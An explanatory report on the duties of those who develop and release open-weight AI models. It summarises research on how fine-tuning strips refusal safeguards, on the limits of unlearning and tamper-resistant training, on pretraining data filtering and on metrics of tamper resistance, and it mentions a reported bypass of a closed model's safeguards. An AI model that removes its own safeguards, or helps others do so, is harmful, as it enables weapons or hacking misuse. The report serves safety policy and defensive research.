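# Release duties for highly capable open-weight AI models: from vetted researchers to worldwide distributors

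## What it means to release a model's weights

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models closed, which means they sell access to the models but keep the weights on computers they control. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 3 to 12 months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, so abilities that worry governments in a closed model soon appear in models that anyone can copy. Governments, companies and researchers therefore disagree about what the people who publish, change, host and deploy open-weight models should have to do. Much of the disagreement arises because publishing the weights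 cannot be undone and removes most of the means by which a developer could later prevent misuse.

### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

A language model converts an input, such as a question, into an output by passing it through a very large set of numerical parameters, called weights. According to a 2024 report on open models by NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the US Department of Commerce, developers train a model by running many examples through it and adjusting the weights to meet a chosen objective. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. They cost almost nothing to copy, but producing them for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts.

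Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small amount of data to change how it behaves. It can teach a model a language missing from the original training data, or stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Other changes need no new data. Quantization stores each weight less precisely to save memory, pruning deletes some of the weights, and merging combines several models into one. All of these methods typically take far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and NTIA expected that difference to grow.

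People often call downloadable models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few conditions on reuse. Most developers of downloadable models do not release the training data or training code, and some, including Meta, attach restrictive licences. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that this difference matters for transparency, because outsiders without the data and code cannot rebuild a model or fully check how it was made. It adds that the weights alone are enough for misuse, because anyone who has them can run and retrain the model whatever the licence says. The paper's example is Meta's models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although the licence explicitly prohibited military purposes.

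The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also ranks models by how open they are. Outsiders cannot use the least open models at all. They can use more open ones through an app, then through a programming interface (API), then through an API that also lets customers fine-tune. Next come models with downloadable weights, and the most open are those whose weights, data and code are all released without restrictions on use. The step to downloadable weights matters most for safety because, before it, even a customer who fine-tunes a model through an API sends every request to the developer's computers, and the developer can refuse it.

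### The controls that end on release

In June 2026 Anthropic used most of the controls available to a closed developer. On 9 June it released two versions of one underlying model, giving Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity work and releasing Fable 5, which had heavy safeguards, to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of protection. The company had trained the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, checked each exchange as it happened and blocked those that looked harmful. Staff also reviewed past use for patterns of abuse, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company kept customers' data for 30 days partly to make this possible.

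Then Amazon researchers reported a way round the safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and the company, which could not check nationality in real time, switched both models off for everyone. It spent the next two weeks training a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms on ordinary coding work. Anthropic first restored Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, then returned Fable to the general public on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic disputed the need for the order because its tests showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Whether or not the order was needed, a developer had withdrawn a model from a very large number of users, repaired its safeguards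 and restored access.

With published weights, almost none of those steps would have been possible.

| Control | In a closed service | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Sits inside the weights | Travels with the file, but further training can remove it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Run on the developer's computers | Run only if the user chooses to run them |
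| Monitoring | The developer can search for patterns of misuse | Ends, because requests never reach the developer |
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer picks its customers and can drop them | End, because running a file takes no account |
| Patches | One change covers every user | The developer can offer a new version; users may keep the old one |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Ends, because the copies remain |

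Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. This admission is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes large open-weight models itself. But the conclusion is slightly too strong, as other parts of the framework show. Choices about training data also still apply after release, because downstream users cannot reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. Developers can also ship a filter with the weights. Anyone can disable it, but it still prevents accidents and deters unskilled abusers.

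The safeguards on closed models can fail too. Users get around them with cleverly worded requests, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a method that defeats Fable's protections across the board. But the developer of a closed model still has a chance to notice misuse and respond. Some users of open-weight models are also supervised. The largest models need more hardware than most people own, so many users rent it, and the rental company can watch for abuse and close accounts. This gives the company some of the control that the developer gave up, though it may not use it.

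### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterward. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which is a real obstacle to casual abusers, but anyone who saved a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. Some releases don't depend on a platform at all. NTIA cites the French company Mistral AI, which published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party controls the distribution.

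Flaws also persist after release. If researchers discover that a released model has a dangerous ability or a weakness that attackers can exploit, the developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it cannot make anyone install the correction. Businesses that built products on the old weights keep the flaw until they update, and a person who wanted the dangerous ability has good reason to keep the old file.

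Most of a developer's duties have to come before publication, while it still holds the sole copy and can change what reaches the public. These duties include testing the model, removing hazardous material from the training data, bringing in outside auditors and deciding whether to publish at all. After publication, a developer can still usefully track modified versions on public platforms, share warnings and help others prepare. But for a model found to be unacceptably dangerous after release, Tse and colleagues offer only "ecosystem-level responses", meaning action by hosts, defenders and everyone else.

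Acting before release is difficult because, as NTIA noted in 2024, most research on what models can do uses models that are already out. The evidence that would justify holding a model back may therefore appear only after its release. Duties before release must rest on tests and forecasts, which will sometimes delay a harmless model. A developer that waits too long can still publish after users have lost some months of benefit, but it cannot undo a release that came too early. This is a good argument for delay where the evidence is unclear, but a much weaker one for permanent bans.

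### What openness is for

Delaying a release is a loss only if open weights are worth having, and their defenders make a substantial case that they are. The best-known industry statement of that case is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on Microsoft's website that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

Research is often listed among the main benefits of releasing weights. Scientists who study how a model works internally need to read and alter its parameters, which an ordinary API does not allow. With the weights, they can also repeat a developer's experiments and attack the model with the same tools a real adversary would use. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI".

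Running a model on one's own machines has other benefits. A hospital or bank can process confidential records without sending them to an outside company, and a clinic without a reliable internet connection can still use the model. Communities can adapt a model to a language that large developers neglect; NTIA cites one that researchers in Taiwan adapted to local language and culture. The letter's signatories put more emphasis on competition. Start-ups and universities can build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and a business can use a small, cheap model for routine work and save the expensive ones for hard problems. The signatories expect competition to spread from model developers to cloud services, chips and applications.

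The Fable shutdown also made concrete the fear that a supplier can cut off service. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.AI, launched its GLM-5.2 model one day after Fable was shut down and cited the American order as proof that customers cannot rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%. Weeks later, after an intruder broke into Hugging Face, safeguards stopped investigators from using closed American tools to analyse the attacker's code, and they used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

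Examples of these benefits are more common than measurements. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models and had to argue by analogy from open science and open-source software. Commercial interests also influence both sides. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia, an early signatory, gains from every new model that needs chips, while critics of Anthropic, which did not sign, point out that free models compete with its products.

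The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. The letter's signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. In his reply, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposes banning open-weight models as a category and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The two sides disagree about who gains when a dangerous capability spreads. According to the letter, attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. Amodei doubts that this holds in every field. He fears that in biology a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The Hugging Face case supports the letter's argument on cybersecurity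 but has no bearing on biology, so who gains may well depend on the kind of harm.

Some of the benefits do not require worldwide publication. A scientist can study a model's internals without everyone else having the weights. But if only approved recipients can get the weights, a small business that cannot get approval has little protection against a supplier cutting off its access.

### The people on whom duties could fall

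The developer trains the model, decides whether to publish its weights, and is the only party that can act before anyone else has them. A researcher may receive the weights early, under an agreement, to look for dangers. A modifier changes a released model and uses or shares the result, which is called a derivative. A host stores weights for download or runs open-weight models for customers. Hugging Face is the largest download platform. A deployer builds a model into a product or service, such as a tool that drafts medical notes, and deals with its users.

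One organisation can have several of these roles. A university laboratory that fine-tunes a model for an experiment and posts the result is both a researcher and a modifier. A company that publishes weights often also sells access to the same model through its own service, where it keeps all the controls of a closed developer. Responsibility is hardest to assign when a derivative causes harm, because the developer did not make the harmful version, the modifier may be anonymous, and the host may hold thousands of derivatives that nobody has examined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability for modified models as an unsettled question for policymakers.

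### Capability, reach and ease of adaptation

Suppose a university group trains a powerful model and sends the weights to ten laboratories, and a company posts the same file on a public platform. The model has the same capabilities in both cases and is equally easy for someone with a given skill and budget to retrain. The cases differ only in reach, meaning how many people can get the weights and on what conditions. The university knows its ten recipients, whereas the company cannot list everyone who has the file. The university can therefore write terms into an agreement, warn every recipient when somebody finds a flaw, and ask them to delete their copies.

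It seems reasonable to ask more of the company, but how much more depends on two other scales. One is capability, which is what the model can do, including after someone has removed its safeguards. For a modest translation model, neither release needs much beyond decent documentation. If the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, even ten laboratories may be too many unless they guard their copies well, because a single leak would make the university's model as widely available as the company's.

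Ease of adaptation is how little skill, money and time it takes to turn the released file into something dangerous. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and fine-tuning the largest models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits direct modification to well-resourced groups. Wide reach weakens that protection. When only the ten laboratories have the file, only ten known teams could make a dangerous derivative. After a public release, one capable team anywhere can remove the safeguards and post the altered version, which people with no technical skill can download and run as it is.

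## How fine-tuning removes safeguards, and what resists it

How capable that team must be depends on what the safeguard changed inside the model. Most open-weight models rely on refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes a nearly finished model on examples of declining dangerous requests. The model has already acquired most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase of training on trillions of words of text. Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves most of that knowledge in place, so someone removing the safeguard only has to change the responses again, without supplying the knowledge.

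### Why refusals are easy to remove

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested Meta's Llama 3 models before and after removing their refusals. They measured knowledge with WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions whose answers are harmless in themselves but require the kind of expertise needed for weapons work in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. They measured compliance by the share of openly dangerous requests the models answered. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of these requests and the altered ones up to 95%, while scores on the knowledge questions hardly changed.

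Other companies' models have the same weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and graded their answers to harmful requests from 0, a refusal, to 1, specific and convincing help. It counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its score on a general test, because a badly damaged model may agree to everything and still be useless to a criminal. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including the five with special defences against this kind of change.

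*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them harder. It also reports that thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards already exist.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. For example, a company can erode a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on the company's own harmless documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned protected models on ordinary encyclopedia text, and one of the strongest defences then available quickly stopped working. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a well-meaning modifier could publish such a model or sell access to it, and malicious users could then find that it answers what the original refused. Good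 intentions are therefore a poor reason to exempt a modifier from testing, since only a new test would show whether the safeguard survived.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as a model's dangerous capability with its safeguards removed minus its dangerous capability with them intact. Measuring it directly would take realistic weapons questions with expert answers. They know of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They use a stand-in that multiplies two fractions:

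*effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests answered*

A model scores zero if it refuses every request, however capable it is, or if it answers every request incorrectly.

Among the Llama models, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion. Suppose that removing the safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95% at both sizes. The small model's effective dangerous capability would rise from 0.03 to 0.52, and the large model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The measured results followed this pattern, with most models staying below 0.05 at every size while their safeguards were intact, but scoring higher as size increased once the safeguards were removed. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Tests of the model as shipped miss this growth almost completely,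 which is the main argument for requiring developers to test their models with the safeguards removed.

The stand-in is rough because it assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones. A model that agreed to every request but guessed at random among four options would still score about 0.25. Two model families with ordinary refusal training are also a small sample.

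A small gap between how many dangerous requests a model answers with and without its safeguards does not make the model safe. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 answered many more such requests than related models before anyone modified it, which narrows the gap without making the model less dangerous. Release decisions should rest on what a model can do after its safeguards are removed. The gap is more useful as a measure of how much an ordinary safety test misses.

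### Changing a finished model: unlearning and tamper-resistant training

If refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in place, the obvious remedy is to remove it. Unlearning methods try to do this to a finished model. A common approach pushes the model's internal activity toward random noise when it processes dangerous text, while keeping that activity steady for other text.

Unlearning can leave most of a model's hazardous knowledge in place. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) reports that an unlearning method called RMU cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's accuracy on biology questions from 70.5% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning attacks, accuracy returned to 64.9% on average. A model could not relearn that much from a short attack unless it had kept most of the knowledge. Tse and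 colleagues also judge that unlearning in general obscures hazardous knowledge, and note that attackers have recovered it by fine-tuning on a handful of unrelated examples.

Tamirisa and colleagues first published TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method designed to withstand such attacks, in 2024. TAR starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning. Each round of training simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, checks how the attacked version responds to dangerous material, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. A second part of the training objective penalises any loss of ability on harmless text.

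Across 26 test attacks, TAR held average accuracy on the biology questions to 35.2%, up from 28.1% before the attacks. The chemistry and cybersecurity models ended at 27.1% and 28.6%, close to random guessing. But the biology version's score on general knowledge fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, a loss that a developer competing for users would be reluctant to accept.

The resistance was also less reliable than it had appeared. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-tested TAR and a similar defence called RepNoise, largely using the original tests, and found that chance alone could decide the result. When the researchers repeated the same attack on RepNoise five times, shuffling the examples each time, some runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. TAR also failed in some repeated runs. Small changes to the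 software, the attack or the wording of the test questions altered the results too.

The claims for TAR have shrunk accordingly, from resisting up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in the claim Qi and colleagues tested to hundreds in the published paper. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Hossain and colleagues write that developers across the field often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last several hundred.

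Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder in some cases and could improve. But a developer who tests its own defence has little reason to keep looking for an attack that breaks it. For both methods, the attack that worked was similar to ones already tried.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Developers can try to keep a model from revealing dangerous information by removing that information from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well this works by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material on dual-use biology, which could serve medicine or weapons. They checked each document against a list of key terms, and more than 90% passed without further review. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents in the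 last phase of training and kept many harmless ones. A stricter version discarded every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models scored no better than chance on a version of the biology test that makes guessing hard, and they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (word fragments). The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text, which had broken one of those defences, did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

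Filtering lasts longer because the attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge. A model that refuses, or one that has gone through unlearning, still has the knowledge in its weights, and a little fine-tuning may be enough to uncover it. Teaching a filtered model takes a large body of good material on the subject and someone with the expertise to choose it. O'Brien and colleagues note that producing the WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost more than $200,000, and those are only a harmless substitute for the real material. They also admit that 10,000 steps is not very much, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be scarcer than compute.

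Filtering does not help when somebody supplies the missing information while using the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked the models each one twice, once alone and once with a summary of the paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. An AI system that can search the web could therefore find some of the information its model lacks.

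O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a system adds little danger, because a person could run the same search. This is convincing for isolated facts but less so for skill, since a novice who finds the right paper may still need help to understand and apply it. Circuit breaking is a later round of training that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material. Combining it with filtering made the models much worse at using the summaries, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text defeated every defence in the study.

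Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Removing toxic writing from the training data does not reliably stop a model from producing it, probably because insulting someone takes no precise knowledge. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when it removes a whole technical field and less well for narrow scientific topics. They leave open whether it can work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Removing everything useful for breaking into computers might leave a model unable to help protect them.

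Results also depend on how well the developer filters. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of models at Anthropic. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and useful abilities survived, but the models kept much of the harmful knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which the filtering in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss proved ineffective, and they criticize developers for often not publishing how much data they removed. A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore weak evidence about the model until somebody has tested the result.

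Nobody yet knows how well the *Deep Ignorance* result applies to the largest models. The study's models were small and trained on far less text than commercial ones, and larger models may be able to infer missing facts from material the filter did not remove. The original biology test can also mislead, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had to remove questions that could be guessed from such cues.

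### Capabilities that a developer can withhold

Filtering takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine laboratories. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing that knowledge in a removable part of the model. The method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive field before training begins. Training on virology papers, for example, updates the virology module more often than the general weights, which are sometimes frozen altogether. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, and deleting it leaves a model that performs almost as if it had never seen the papers.

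The researchers tested GRAM on an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Removing the modules worked nearly as well as filtering the training data. When the researchers fine-tuned the reduced model on the missing subjects, it resisted relearning them about as well as a filtered model did, whereas a model that had gone through unlearning recovered almost all of what it had lost. GRAM produced all five versions they compared in one training run, while filtering would have taken five. It also did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, which could be important because real training data is often labelled that poorly.

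A developer could use the method to publish the general weights and give the virology module only to vetted laboratories. This would preserve more of the benefit of openness than withholding the whole model, but security would then depend on keeping the module from leaking. The module is an extra piece of the same network, so after a single leak, people could use it to restore the missing knowledge to any public copy.

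The evidence on GRAM so far comes from models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models. It notes that the experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out dangerous tasks, and that some knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. No one has yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. Withheld modules are promising for the next generation of open-weight models, but developers cannot yet rely on them for a release.

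### Scoring how hard a model is to adapt

If duties are to rise with ease of adaptation, someone has to measure it. A comparison of the model before and after an attack loses useful information, because a safeguard that fails at once and one that holds for most of the attack can end in the same place. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore test the model repeatedly while they fine-tune it. At step *t* they calculate:

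*score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)*

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong. Capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying the two prevents a developer from earning a high score by wrecking the model. The overall result, which they call the tamper resistance integral, is the area under the curve of these scores from step 0 to the end of the attack at step *T*:

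*TRI = ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × capability(t) dt*

Two hypothetical models, A and B, each undergo a 500-step attack and are tested every 100 steps. To keep the arithmetic simple, both have a capability of 0.60 throughout.

| Step | A: safety | A: score | B: safety | B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
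| 400 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The two models would get equal scores in tests run only before and after the attack. Averaging each pair of neighbouring scores, multiplying by the 100 steps between them and adding up the results gives an estimated area of 180 for A and 108 for B. The published formula stops there, but the published scores all lie below 1, so Dahlgren and Muhamed appear to have divided by the length of the attack. Dividing by 500 gives 0.36 for A and 0.22 for B. If A's defence had damaged the model, so that its capability dropped to 0.20 by step 100 and stayed there, its result would fall to 0.15, below B's, even with the same safety figures.

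Something like this happened to TAR. The model with TAR scored 0.145, the lowest of the 11 models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested. Its safety averaged an excellent 0.917, but only because it answered nearly all questions wrong, including the dangerous ones. Its capability averaged 0.144, less than random guessing would earn on four-option questions. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, a small model with no special defence, came first at 0.358.

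That ranking exposes a weakness of the score. A model scores as safer if it knows little biology, even if nothing would stop an attacker from teaching it, so the score mixes starting knowledge with resistance. The best of the three defended models scored 0.321 and a closely related model without those defences scored 0.316, a difference that means little on tests of only 100 questions each. The attacks lasted 500 steps, a twentieth of the longest one in *Deep Ignorance*, so the score could miss much of the advantage of filtering. The score also averages over the whole run, but an attacker would use only the most useful version of the model from that run. The average is good for comparing defences in a laboratory, but a release rule should use the worst result from the strongest attack.

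Regulators might find the dollar cost of an attack easier to work with. The 2026 essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the computing for the longest *Deep Ignorance* attack cost about $200. It treats the price of training an equivalent model from scratch as a ceiling, because no attacker would pay more than that to break a safeguard. The ceiling falls with computing costs, which the essay estimates will drop by a factor of 1.4 a year if only hardware improves, and by a factor of about 4.2 if algorithms also keep improving at their recent rate. To keep the price of an attack above $10,000 for three years, a safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 to break today in the slower case and more than $700,000 in the faster one.

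Larger models might be harder to retrain, and the essay expresses this as

*C = C₀ × (N/N₀)ᵏ*

where *C* is the cost of breaking a safeguard on a model with *N* parameters and *C₀* the known cost for a model with *N₀*. The exponent *k* describes how fast the cost rises with size; at *k* = 1, a model ten times larger costs ten times as much to break. Starting from $200 at 7 billion parameters, and assuming the slower fall in costs, a model with 700 billion parameters would meet the $10,000 target only if *k* were slightly above 1. A model with 70 billion would need a *k* above 2.

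The value of *k* is unknown, and research for the essay turned up no published measurements. The GRAM experiments offer a hint. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, fine-tuning restored less of the withheld or filtered knowledge relative to a model trained on everything. But the larger models were still better at the missing subjects in absolute terms, which is what matters to someone planning an attack.

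The $200 covers only computing. Suitable data and expertise could cost far more, although AI agents that can do the engineering are making the expertise cheaper. If someone then posts the altered model online, other attackers can use it without paying these costs.

### What a regulator could accept as proof

Makers of safes faced a similar problem, since a burglar with enough time and equipment can open any safe. Qi and colleagues cite the safe makers' solution, a rating called TL-15, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or better tools, but buyers can use it because its limits are clear.

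A regulator could accept the same kind of claim about a model: that a named team, with a stated budget and stated methods, failed to raise its dangerous capability above a set level. The failures of earlier tests suggest further requirements. The team should be independent of the developer and free to invent attacks, because TAR and RepNoise failed against small variations that their developers had not tested. It should repeat each attack several times and report the worst result. Tse and colleagues want the tests to cover every kind of change a user could make, including pruning, merging and quantization as well as fine-tuning. The team should also test the model after harmless fine-tuning, and with access to relevant documents or a search tool. It should confirm that the model still works, because a broken model could otherwise pass.

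Several kinds of evidence that developers often offer should not be enough. A high refusal rate in the published version measures a safeguard that users can remove. Attacks on unlearning have shown that a model can score low on WMDP and still retain hazardous knowledge. A record of careful filtering is useful, and auditors could check it, but it has to come with tests of the finished model. The number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands means little unless the developer also reports the type of attack and its cost.

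No test can show that a safeguard is permanent. O'Brien and colleagues point out that even their strongest attacks give only a lower bound on what a model might do, because a better attack may exist. A rating should therefore carry a date, and a regulator should expect its value to shrink as computing gets cheaper. An expired rating can block the next release, but the published weights will remain in circulation.

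How much weight a regulator should give a rating depends on the harm. For a model that could substantially help someone cause a pandemic, the regulator should assume that the safeguard will eventually fail and ask whether the release would be acceptable without it. For fraud or simple hacking, a safeguard that costs a few thousand dollars to break could still keep out many casual abusers if hosts take down altered copies faster than people can find them.

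## How far open models trail closed ones, and what the delay is worth

People whom misuse would harm need time to prepare in case the safeguards on published weights eventually fail. They usually get some, because a closed model tends to reach a dangerous ability first. The lag is the time between then and the release of an open-weight model with the same ability. Published estimates range from three to ten months, and much of the variation comes from testers measuring different things.

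### One model, several lags

Testers measure an open model's lag by finding the most recent leading closed model that it can match on the same tasks. In mid-2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute made this comparison for hacking with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the results on 70 short tasks. A data analyst with little security training could manage the easiest, while the hardest require ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, so the lag was a little over four months.

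The institute also ran the models through a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which makes the lag almost seven months. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such simulations and because a model may stall either for lack of hacking skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going. The difference between short-task and simulation results was larger for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulation it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that had not been among the leaders.

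The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rates the model equal to Opus 4.6 on hacking. On overall ability, which includes mathematics, science and software, it rates the model equal only to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. This puts the models on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests.

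All these figures measure how long ago closed models first reached the level of ability that open models have just matched. Open models may take more or less time to match today's best closed model.

### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months also leaves open how much more the closed models can do. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length means the hours a human expert would need. Leading closed models of early 2026 reached about 3.2 hours, and the open-weight GLM-5 trailed them by 5.7 months. If the length that closed models can handle doubles every *D* months, and open models follow *L* months behind, then

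*closed task length ÷ open task length = 2^(L/D)*

Since 2019, the length of tasks that AI models can handle has doubled every 9.8 months on average. At that pace, a lag of 5.7 months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.5 times as long as open models can. For models released since 2024, the doubling time is 5.7 months, so the same lag means tasks twice as long. If the doubling time fell to three months, closed models would handle tasks 3.7 times as long. Open developers would have to shorten their lag whenever the frontier sped up to keep the gap in ability from growing.

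The gap in hours between closed and open models grows even when both double at the same constant pace. If closed models are at 3.2 hours and open models are at half that, the gap is 1.6 hours. After both double, closed models are at 6.4 hours and the gap is 3.2 hours.

The frontier sped up in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and AISI counts their gains among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. CAISI later compared several models on ExploitBench, which scores how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks and Mythos Preview 57.2%. So in June the best open model was four months behind by the calendar, but it scored little more than a third as much as the best closed one.

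### Has the gap narrowed?

The longest series of estimates comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one index of general ability. In October 2025 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index, since January 2023. In May 2026 it put the average for the first five months of that year at four months and 8 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

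For each day in the period, Epoch found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test scores, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This standard is generous, and when Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

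The estimated lag of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, depends heavily on the standard used. It scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from that November (153.5), so by score alone it was five to eight months behind. But the uncertainty range around its score, 148 to 159, included the score of GPT-5.5, which was released three days later.

The evidence that the gap has narrowed comes mainly from hacking tests by Britain's AISI, which measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for the 2026 models. This evidence covers only hacking, from 2025 to the first half of 2026, and depends on one institute's tests and two recent models. On Epoch's general index the lag grew slightly, but the averages are hard to compare because one covers five months and the other almost three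 years.

Later evidence gives no sign that the narrowing continued. Z.ai followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranked it first among open-weight models on Epoch's separate index of hacking ability, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch and the British institute use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the lag has grown again.

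| Measured by | Models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models since January 2023 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| AISI, internal tests | Open models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
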